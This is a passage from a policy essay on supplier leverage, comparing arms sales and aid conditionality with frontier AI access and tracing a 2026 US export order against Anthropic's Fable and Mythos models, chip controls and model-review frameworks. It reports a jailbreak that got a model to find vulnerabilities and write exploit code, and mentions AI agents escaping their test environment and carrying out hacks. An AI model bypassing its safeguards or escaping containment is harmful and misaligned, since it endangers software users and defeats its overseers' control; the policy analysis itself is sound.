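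A buyer's need for support gives a supplier little leverage if a rival can provide a complete replacement. In Egypt's case, the Soviet Union could offer training and spare parts along with the weapons. The need for support gives a supplier leverage mainly after the buyer has built its forces around that supplier's equipment, as Jordan had.

A buyer can also keep some weapons working after the seller cuts off support. Iran had bought American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supporting them. This reduced what the fleet could do, but Iran kept some of the jets flying through its war with Iraq and for decades afterwards by stripping parts from other aircraft, making its own parts and smuggling in others.

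Saudi Arabia is the hardest case to explain this way. It had no close substitute for the F-35 and would depend on American support, so Washington could probably have held out for more, but it seems to have wanted the sale more than the condition. Saudi Arabia is the largest customer for American arms and was under attack from groups backed by Iran. Its defence minister had also travelled to Washington to lobby for the jets, according to Morganbesser's *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (2026). Even a government with plenty of leverage can choose to use it for goals other than safety.

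Legislation may also help explain why Turkey and Saudi Arabia fared differently. Trump could drop the link to Israel because it was only a policy. He had also wanted to sell to Turkey, and in July he said he would lift sanctions on it, as Aviation Week reported in *Trump Wants Turkish Defense Sanctions Lifted*. But he couldn't lawfully supply the jets while Turkey kept its S-400s, because Congress had written that condition into law. It is easier for negotiators to refuse to drop a condition when they don't have the power to drop it. But the law could also block a deal that would improve security in a way Congress hadn't foreseen.

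These cases are well known, and people tend to remember dramatic bargains better than routine ones. Statistical studies of arms sales and influence can test the pattern across more countries.

### Is a model more like a fighter or a rifle?

A buyer of frontier model access depends on its supplier every day, as a buyer of F-35s does. The developer has more control than the fighter's manufacturer, because it can end the service at once, whereas an air force cut off from spare parts could keep flying for some time.

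That much control also gives buyers a reason not to buy. The Emirates objected to restrictions on how they could operate the F-35, and a government might object even more to a foreign company that could read its military's questions to an AI model. A developer could offer some privacy or guarantee continued service, but it would then have less power to enforce its conditions.

Rivals also catch up more quickly with AI models than with fighters. Israel has flown the F-35 for a decade, and no other country in the region has it yet. Turkey has waited seven years without finding an equal. If Anthropic was right about how soon others would match Mythos, a state that rejects a developer's conditions might wait only a year for a similar model from someone else. It would still be behind if the best developers kept improving. A developer's leverage is therefore probably strongest just after a release,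 over customers who need the best model.

Switching AI models may also be easier than switching fighter aircraft, which requires an air force to retrain pilots and mechanics and replace weapons and spare parts. An organisation that changes models has to rewrite and retest its software, but this doesn't usually take years. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that the work can be slow in classified systems.

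Model weights are more like rifles. They keep working without the manufacturer's help, and an owner can pass them on without telling anyone. Weights can spread even more easily than rifles, because a government that gives away a copy still has its own.

The comparison between model weights and rifles isn't exact. Weights need chips and electricity to run, much as a rifle needs ammunition, but the developer usually doesn't control these, so any leverage they provide belongs to chip makers and the governments that regulate them. Weights also go out of date much faster than rifles. A buyer that wants the next version has a reason to keep its promises about the current one, if the developer can detect violations and no rival will sell the buyer an equally good model.

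## Is there measured evidence that competition weakens conditions?

There is some measured evidence, mostly from arms sales and foreign aid. Borrowers with a second lender seem to keep fewer of their promises to the first. It is more doubtful that the first lender also asks less of them, and the best-known estimate of that effect is probably much too large.

Comparing countries that have a rival offer with countries that don't can mislead, because rival offers aren't made at random. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Rival suppliers tend to court countries with oil or a useful location, and those countries might get easy terms from everyone. Competition would then look more powerful than it is. It could also look weaker than it is, because China and other emerging powers lend a good deal to countries with weak institutions, where the World Bank would normally want more conditions.

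Even a fair comparison of contracts might miss whether governments carry out the conditions they agree to, since a government can agree to twenty and carry out five. The comparison would also leave out any government that turned down the deal entirely, because there would be no contract to count.

### Arms sales

*Arms as Influence* (Sislin 1994) examines 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to influence other countries through arms sales and military aid. Sislin tested 16 factors that might explain success or failure, using a logit model to estimate how each one changes the odds. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States supplied a larger share of the country's weapons. This fits the case of Jordan, whose mostly Western equipment made Soviet missiles a poor alternative. Promises and rewards also improved the odds, as did dealing with a civilian government.

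A large American share is only an indirect sign that a country had no alternative supplier, though. It could also mean that the two governments were close and would have agreed anyway. The United States also chose when to apply pressure, and it may have avoided countries it expected to refuse. Attempts to apply pressure were more successful in the first half of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was already selling arms, so the presence of a rival supplier didn't make American pressure useless.

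The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* also casts doubt on the idea that buyers will quickly find another supplier whenever Washington suspends or restricts a sale. At the time, the United States had nearly 40 per cent of the world's arms trade, more than twice Russia's share.

Armed drones spread despite American restrictions. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, and that 18 more countries got them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States sold armed drones to only one new country in that period, France. Overall, nondemocracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

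These figures are good evidence of who obtained drones, but weaker evidence of why. Nondemocracies may have wanted drones more, for instance to fight rebels at home, and a decade of American strikes had shown everyone what drones could do. Only three countries had them before 2011, so there is little earlier history to compare. Seven of the 18 countries got armed drones without buying from China, so some would probably have obtained them despite American restrictions even if China had sold none.

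### World Bank loans and Chinese money

The World Bank often makes its loans conditional on reforms, such as selling state companies or fighting corruption. China usually doesn't ask for such reforms. *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2017) used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 to test whether the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans where China was also giving aid.

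Hernandez's headline result is that borrowers get 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, but the results table in his 2015 working paper points to a much smaller effect. At the headline rate, an increase of five percentage points would remove more than half of the conditions.

The table gives −0.153 as the effect of raising the logarithm of Chinese aid by one, which means multiplying the aid by about 2.7. The text reports this as a 16 per cent cut in the number of conditions. But the table reports marginal effects, which normally measure changes in the number itself, and its other figures are believable only on that reading. For example, the same regression gives 1.289 for each extra economic sector that a loan covers. This is believable as about 1.3 more conditions, but as a proportional effect it would mean that one more sector multiplies the number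 of conditions by 3.6.

If the figure for China is also a count, multiplying Chinese aid by 2.7 removes about 0.15 of a condition, or roughly one per cent, from a loan that typically has between 10 and 20. A country that went from no Chinese aid to $47 million a year, the average for a low-income African country, would have either 0.6 or 2.7 fewer conditions, depending on whether the calculation used millions of dollars or single dollars. The larger reduction would matter to a borrower, but it still falls far short of the headline claim.

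The model deals with part of the selection problem. It compares each country with itself over time, removes changes that affected all countries in the same year, and uses Chinese aid from the year before. It also controls for factors such as debt, income and how often the country votes with the United States at the United Nations. It can't rule out a change inside one country that affects how both lenders treat it, such as a new government that Beijing likes and the World Bank trusts.

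The effect is also fragile. Of the four regressions on Chinese aid over the full period, three give about −0.15 and one gives −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Combined aid from China, India and three Arab donors has no clear effect on conditions for African borrowers as a whole. When the model includes both Chinese and Kuwaiti aid, Kuwaiti aid is associated with more conditions, and the two effects roughly cancel.

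Hernandez also expected better-off countries to gain most from Chinese competition, since they have more bargaining power, but found the effect only in low-income ones. He suggests that China's focus on poor countries gives those countries more options. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the result.

One comparison does favour competition as the explanation. Western governments help run the World Bank and have little reason to undercut it, and their aid is not associated with fewer World Bank conditions. After 2000, British and French aid was associated with more.

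#### Was it China, or Washington?

The average World Bank project in Africa had at least 20 conditions in almost every year from the late 1980s to 2007, but only 7.6 in 2013. China's growing lending may have contributed to this drop, but so may a change in the Bank's own approach. In 2005, the Bank replaced its structural adjustment loans with a type of lending less focused on quick economic reforms (Clark and Dolan, 2020, *Pleasing the Principal*).

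Clark and Dolan examined the conditions on these newer loans around the world from 2005 to 2018. Countries that voted with the United States more than usual got fewer conditions, and on softer subjects. Chinese aid did not affect how strict the conditions were. In interviews, the Bank's leaders and staff gave no evidence that American officials intervened for friendly countries. Clark and Dolan think staff design easier programmes for these countries on their own, either to please the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, or because they share its outlook. So a borrower can get easier terms without having a rival offer.

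This doesn't explain Hernandez's result, because his model already accounts for voting at the United Nations. The results may differ partly because the studies cover different countries. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, looked beyond Africa but found that China challenged the Bank's practice particularly in Africa. Maroof also separated binding conditions, which determine whether the Bank pays, from benchmarks, which only track progress. Hernandez gives every condition equal weight, so a loan with fewer conditions could have lost only minor ones.

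#### Borrowers that leave

Counts of conditions can miss the biggest losses of leverage. When Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank planned to help finance reconstruction. They wanted freer markets, more transparency and an end to short-term oil-backed loans. China then offered a $2 billion oil-backed loan, to be repaid over 17 years. As Hernandez recounts, Angola took the loan and refused the reform programme. The World Bank's database has no conditions for Angola, so the country is missing from his regressions.

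Sometimes the rival's deal changes instead of the existing lenders' conditions. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals-for-infrastructure deal with China, worth at least 90 per cent of Congo's GDP. If it had signed, it would have lost a large debt-relief package from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments. Congo cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the use of mining assets as collateral. The older lenders kept their condition because China wasn't offering to replace the debt relief.

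### Do borrowers keep their promises?

Losing a condition matters less if nobody was going to enforce it. According to Hernandez, Svensson studied about 200 World Bank reform programmes and found that the Bank's payments didn't depend on whether borrowers had reformed. Kilby later found that poor compliance did reduce payments, but only for countries that weren't political allies of the United States.

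Chinese development finance seems to weaken compliance with World Bank agreements. Between 2000 and 2014, governments in sub-Saharan Africa that received more of it were less likely to do what they had agreed with the Bank, based on the Bank's ratings of government performance on projects in 42 countries. This is probably because a government with Chinese finance needs the Bank less, and because the Bank finds it harder to make credible threats when a borrower can leave.

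This evidence deals with selection better than Hernandez's does because it uses an instrumental variable, something that changes how much Chinese money a country gets without otherwise affecting its behaviour. The instrument combines differences in how likely each country is to receive Chinese finance with changes over time that affect all countries. The result holds up, but the assumption that the instrument affects behaviour only through Chinese money is hard to test. A rise in commodity prices, for instance, might increase Chinese lending and also make some governments less interested in pleasing the World Bank. The ratings are also imperfect, since Clark and Dolan cite evidence that the Bank rates politically important countries more favourably.

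Chinese loans have conditions too, which limits how attractive they are. Mattlin and Nojonen (2011) argue in *Conditionality in Chinese bilateral lending* that China avoids conditions only if the word means the kind of reforms the World Bank asks for, such as privatisation. *How China Collateralizes* describes borrowers' export revenue passing through offshore accounts that the lender typically controls. In the earlier bargaining calculation, terms like these reduce the value of the rival's offer and leave the first lender with more leverage.

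The loss of leverage may also be temporary. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* points out that countries borrowing from China eventually return to the IMF, even though more Chinese credit might look like the easy choice.

### Africa after the Soviet Union withdrew

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to compare the same African countries before and after the end of the Cold War. Their governments lost a rival source of support at that point, for reasons that had little to do with any one of them.

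In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), the political scientist Thad Dunning studied sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997 and found that Western aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only from 1987 on, as Soviet competition in the region faded. He argues that earlier threats to cut off aid weren't credible because a donor that feared losing an ally to Moscow would keep paying whatever the ally did.

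But much else changed when the Cold War ended, and Western governments may have started to care more about democracy once they no longer needed anti-communist allies. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) includes changing donor preferences in its model. In data from 1973 to 2010, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War but, on average, not afterwards. Autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. Similarly, in the recent sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, the US government had leverage but wanted other things more.

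*Did aid promote democracy* (2015) offers another explanation for Africa's political opening, which is that donors gave more technical assistance and so could watch more closely how governments spent money. Rulers then had less to hand out to supporters and had to concede political rights to their opponents. But this explanation also assumes that rulers had few other ways to pay their supporters. A second patron might have given them another way, so closer monitoring and less competition between patrons could have brought about the opening together.

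### What carries over to AI

These findings apply most directly to a recipient state that can choose between American and Chinese AI. They suggest that the United States should worry at least as much about whether such a state obeys American conditions as about whether it accepts them. A state might sign an American agreement to keep chips or models from leaking to third parties, then enforce it weakly because it expects Washington to tolerate lax enforcement rather than lose a customer to China.

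A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, probably more closely than the World Bank can watch a government carry out reforms. But monitoring doesn't help much if the developer won't act on what it sees. Svensson found that the Bank kept paying borrowers that hadn't reformed. A better test of a developer's leverage would be how often it restricts a valuable customer that has broken the rules, and whether it does so less often when a rival has a similar model.

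A count of the conditions in AI agreements would also miss some states, as with Angola, because a state that downloads an open-weight Chinese model may never negotiate with an American supplier.

We can infer much less from this evidence about a private developer choosing between rival states. The World Bank sets the conditions on its loans and its borrowers try to soften them, whereas in an auction the states would set conditions on the seller. A developer could also move some of its business to the state that asked for least, which a borrowing country can't do. Countries' bids for factories are a closer comparison, though countries that fail to get a factory don't usually feel threatened by it. There are so few frontier developers that there may never be enough deals to measure the effect as Hernandez did.

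## Can a developer's home government stop the auction?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and within five hours nobody could use them. A home government can evidently stop a developer from selling access abroad, at least when the developer obeys the law and keeps the model on its own servers. It's less clear whether the ban was lawful or how much it improved safety.

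### How export law applies to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company in San Francisco might therefore need a licence before it shows its designs to a French engineer on its staff.

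The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes lists of what it controls, but it can also write privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. These "is informed" letters skip much of the usual process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). This makes them faster, which would be very useful to a government that had just learned of a developer's deal with a rival state.

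Selling weights to a foreign government would probably count as an export, since the buyer gets the technology itself. Selling access is different because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely wasn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

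Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. So it's hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make each of its answers an export.

The rules also exempt software that is widely available. A developer that posted its weights online for anyone to download might therefore escape controls that apply to a developer selling access to a few vetted customers. That would be a strange result for safety, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy.

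### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work. American and British government testers had helped Anthropic try to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told the government the release date several times and nobody objected.

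Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with the White House about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

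Accounts of Friday 12 June differ over how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

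At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so by about ten that night it had shut off both models for everyone.

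Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), which cites The Telegraph. A close ally whose testers had helped check Fable's safeguards couldn't use the model, and had nothing to offer that would persuade the US government.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's, but Fable stayed restricted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

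When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos only to some American organisations and was still working with the US government on access for the others, including foreign ones. The government could therefore keep foreign customers waiting without a formal order.

### Was there a danger to stop?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the order. He cited one power to control emerging technology that is essential to national security, and another to stop exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second power fits poorly with a ban on every foreigner. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, so the order mostly affected people in friendly or neutral ones.

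Officials seem to have been worried about more than one jailbreak. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode had already damaged trust. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe.

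One official also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This is a stronger reason to intervene than the jailbreak. If a model can find flaws in software that a government depends on, even a well-guarded release is risky until those flaws are fixed. But that would justify delaying the release, rather than suddenly recalling the model three days afterwards.

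Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over such narrow problems, nearly all new releases would halt. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

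Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system ask every day.

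The government hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness led to the order.

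Anthropic may have partly brought this on itself. It had spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a government would eventually believe it. Frightening states can raise the price of a developer's model, as in the auction theory, but it also gives the developer's home state a reason to take control of the sale.

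### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, including some from people trying to make software safer.

The company also made four broader promises:

- It would give government testers earlier access to important new models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
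- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter ending the controls, which listed similar commitments on finding risks, agreeing on procedures for future models and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and the second condition gives him wide discretion.

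These promises probably matter more for safety than the new classifier. Early testing gives the government a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people have a model, which should make another sudden recall less likely. But a recall could still happen, since government testers had also examined Fable before its launch.

### Is early access still the developer's to give?

On 26 June, without waiting for an order, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a short-term step. Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

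In July the government apparently went further. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's reporting, cites two people who said the White House was deciding which companies could use new frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. One source said future partner lists would need explicit government approval. Another linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies.

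A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the testing and meetings are voluntary and that each company alone decides when and how widely it releases a model. Trump's executive order of 2 June also disclaims any mandatory licence, though someone familiar with the order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". A company can legally refuse, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler also warned in his testimony to Congress, S&P Global reported, that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the route in the order.

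In August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models and showed it to a handful of large companies, but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit their own employees' access.

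This last condition is stricter than it may sound, because a developer normally uses new models to write code and do research well before selling them. Losing them for a month could therefore slow work on the next model. The condition could also prevent accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for a recent series of hacks by AI agents that had escaped their test environment.

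Open-weight models are exempt from the framework. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models with government approval, while others point out that the exemption spares these developers a burden. The exemption is awkward for safety because, as Nolan observes, the framework seems to leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

The "trusted partner" list is as obscure as the rest. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, though outsiders didn't understand how the programme worked. In early September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,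 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month Stan reported that the White House wanted to review new American models before British testers saw them.

A government that controls the list can stop a developer from auctioning early access, but it can also auction that access itself. A foreign state that wants a head start on fixing its software would then have to please Washington instead of Anthropic or OpenAI. It might offer to buy American weapons or to remove Chinese equipment from its telephone networks. None of the published reports suggests that Washington has sold places this way. But without public criteria for choosing partners, other governments cannot tell whether Washington is asking for better security or for something else.

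### Did Washington gain safety or just use its power?

The June order can look like a success for safety. Within 18 days, Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised earlier testing, and OpenAI had agreed to a staged release without receiving an order. No foreign government could have achieved this so quickly. Washington also didn't need to outbid anyone, because Anthropic couldn't take Fable to another country without exporting it.

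The order was powerful partly by accident. In the earlier bargaining example, a home state could impose conditions costing a developer up to 17 if refusing meant losing both its home market, worth 10, and its foreign market, worth 7. The order formally closed only the foreign market, but Anthropic lost both because it couldn't separate its users by nationality. If it could have, it would have lost only the 7, and Washington could have demanded less. Americans would also have kept using a model that officials considered dangerous.

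Developers and their customers now have a good reason to build such checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which employees are foreign nationals and which systems send requests to frontier models. Once these checks exist, a similar order would more effectively keep a model from foreigners but put less pressure on its developer to make it safer.

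The opposite reading is that Washington used great leverage without a clear standard. Two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). According to press accounts, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most experts think is currently impossible.

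Without a standard, it is also hard to rule out that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. It came three months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter. The later limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that the administration was worried about more than one company.

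The second reading seems to fit the order itself better. Washington had enough leverage to close Anthropic's most important products, and used it mainly to get a minor jailbreak fixed and to obtain promises that Anthropic may have been willing to make anyway. The first reading fits what followed better, because the threat of another order now supports early testing at OpenAI as well. But developers may be learning to satisfy particular officials, which won't necessarily make their models safer, because those officials could ask for fewer safeguards next time, as the Pentagon did.

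The order also affected foreign buyers. Some members of the European Parliament called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Austria offered to host Anthropic. At the G7 summit that month, leaders talked about relying less on American companies, although Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that they knew they couldn't ignore the best models. So far this is mostly talk. Kimi K3 isn't as good as Fable, and building a substitute that is would take years and a great deal of money. The fear of losing access may matter more to decisions that last a decade, such as whose data centres to host.

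### Putting the power into law

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government may still be able to threaten another order without any judge having decided whether the first was legal. That uncertainty somewhat reduces Washington's leverage, because a developer with enough money and willingness to take the risk could refuse to comply and sue. But the delay might do the developer too much harm. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, and even a few months without its best models could have been disastrous.

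Congress could strengthen the legal basis for an order against foreign customers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June. The act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote access to items that already fall under the export rules. It wouldn't by itself set safety requirements for models.

Other bills deal with safety more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests for frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand:

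| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Civilian oversight; the revised version has no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

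All three would apply to models at home as well as abroad. That suits the problem better than export law does, because a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. A law that covered every developer would also stop any one developer from gaining customers by refusing a condition that its American competitors accept.

According to Nolan, Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. A statute would also limit bargaining, because a president can't trade away a condition that Congress has written into law, as with Turkey's F-35s. If the law required a model to pass certain tests, a developer would have less to gain by offering the administration money, data centres or political support instead.

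The main drawback of legislation is delay. Lutnick's letter took effect in an afternoon, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. Legislators also can't foresee which abilities will turn out to be dangerous, so any workable law has to leave a regulator some discretion. The bills could limit how officials use that discretion by requiring them to give reasons and meet deadlines.

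### Does China hold its developers as tightly?

China's treatment of Manus suggests that moving abroad doesn't free a company from Beijing's control. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its founders started the business in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

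In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the Manus deal broke Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities reportedly stopped two of the company's founders from leaving China. In April China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. The reaction is, if anything, more striking because Manus had built its product on other companies' models, so the sale didn't involve a frontier model of its own.

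Beijing also restricts travel by people in the AI industry. In 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The American government can use the deemed-export rule to keep a foreign engineer away from a model, but it generally can't stop an American engineer from moving to Vienna. Its methods may even help China. The critic Gary Marcus expected the June order to persuade some Chinese-born researchers in America to go home.

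China controls its developers' models much less tightly. Companies have to register public AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launching them in China. But Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published weights that foreigners can download. Beijing could order them to stop, but that would affect only future models, so it cannot do to Kimi K3 what Lutnick did to Fable.

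Auctioning itself to a foreign buyer would be very risky for a Chinese developer, but releasing a model to the whole world has so far been acceptable. A government that can't accept Washington's conditions, or fears another order like June's, can use such a model, which neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off.

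## How well are chip export controls enforced, and who gains from the exemptions?

A government that wants to limit what a rival state can do with AI, or offer to a developer, has a better chance of stopping chips than almost anything else. Chips have to be physically shipped, while the models that run on them can be sent as files. Few companies besides Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell good ones, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them and has to replace them every few years.

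American chip export controls have worked fairly well against well-known companies but much less well against smugglers. Since 2025, the US government has also allowed some chip exports in return for money.

### How the rules work

The United States can require an export licence for chips made in Taiwan because its rules cover products made abroad with American technology, which include nearly every advanced chip. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

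BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, reviews export license applications, usually together with other departments. It nearly always refuses those subject to a "presumption of denial". Applications reviewed case by case have a real chance, and officials consider who will use the chips and for what. BIS officers can visit a buyer after delivery, though in China they need the government's cooperation. Deliberate violations can bring up to twenty years in prison. Civil penalties can reach roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

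The original controls, introduced in October 2022, covered chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing power of its restricted chips but had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the test for link speed, so both chips then needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but very fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

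| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again from July |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, including an entry that would have controlled the export of some model weights.

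### The terms for the H200

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions a month later:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exports mustn't delay American orders.
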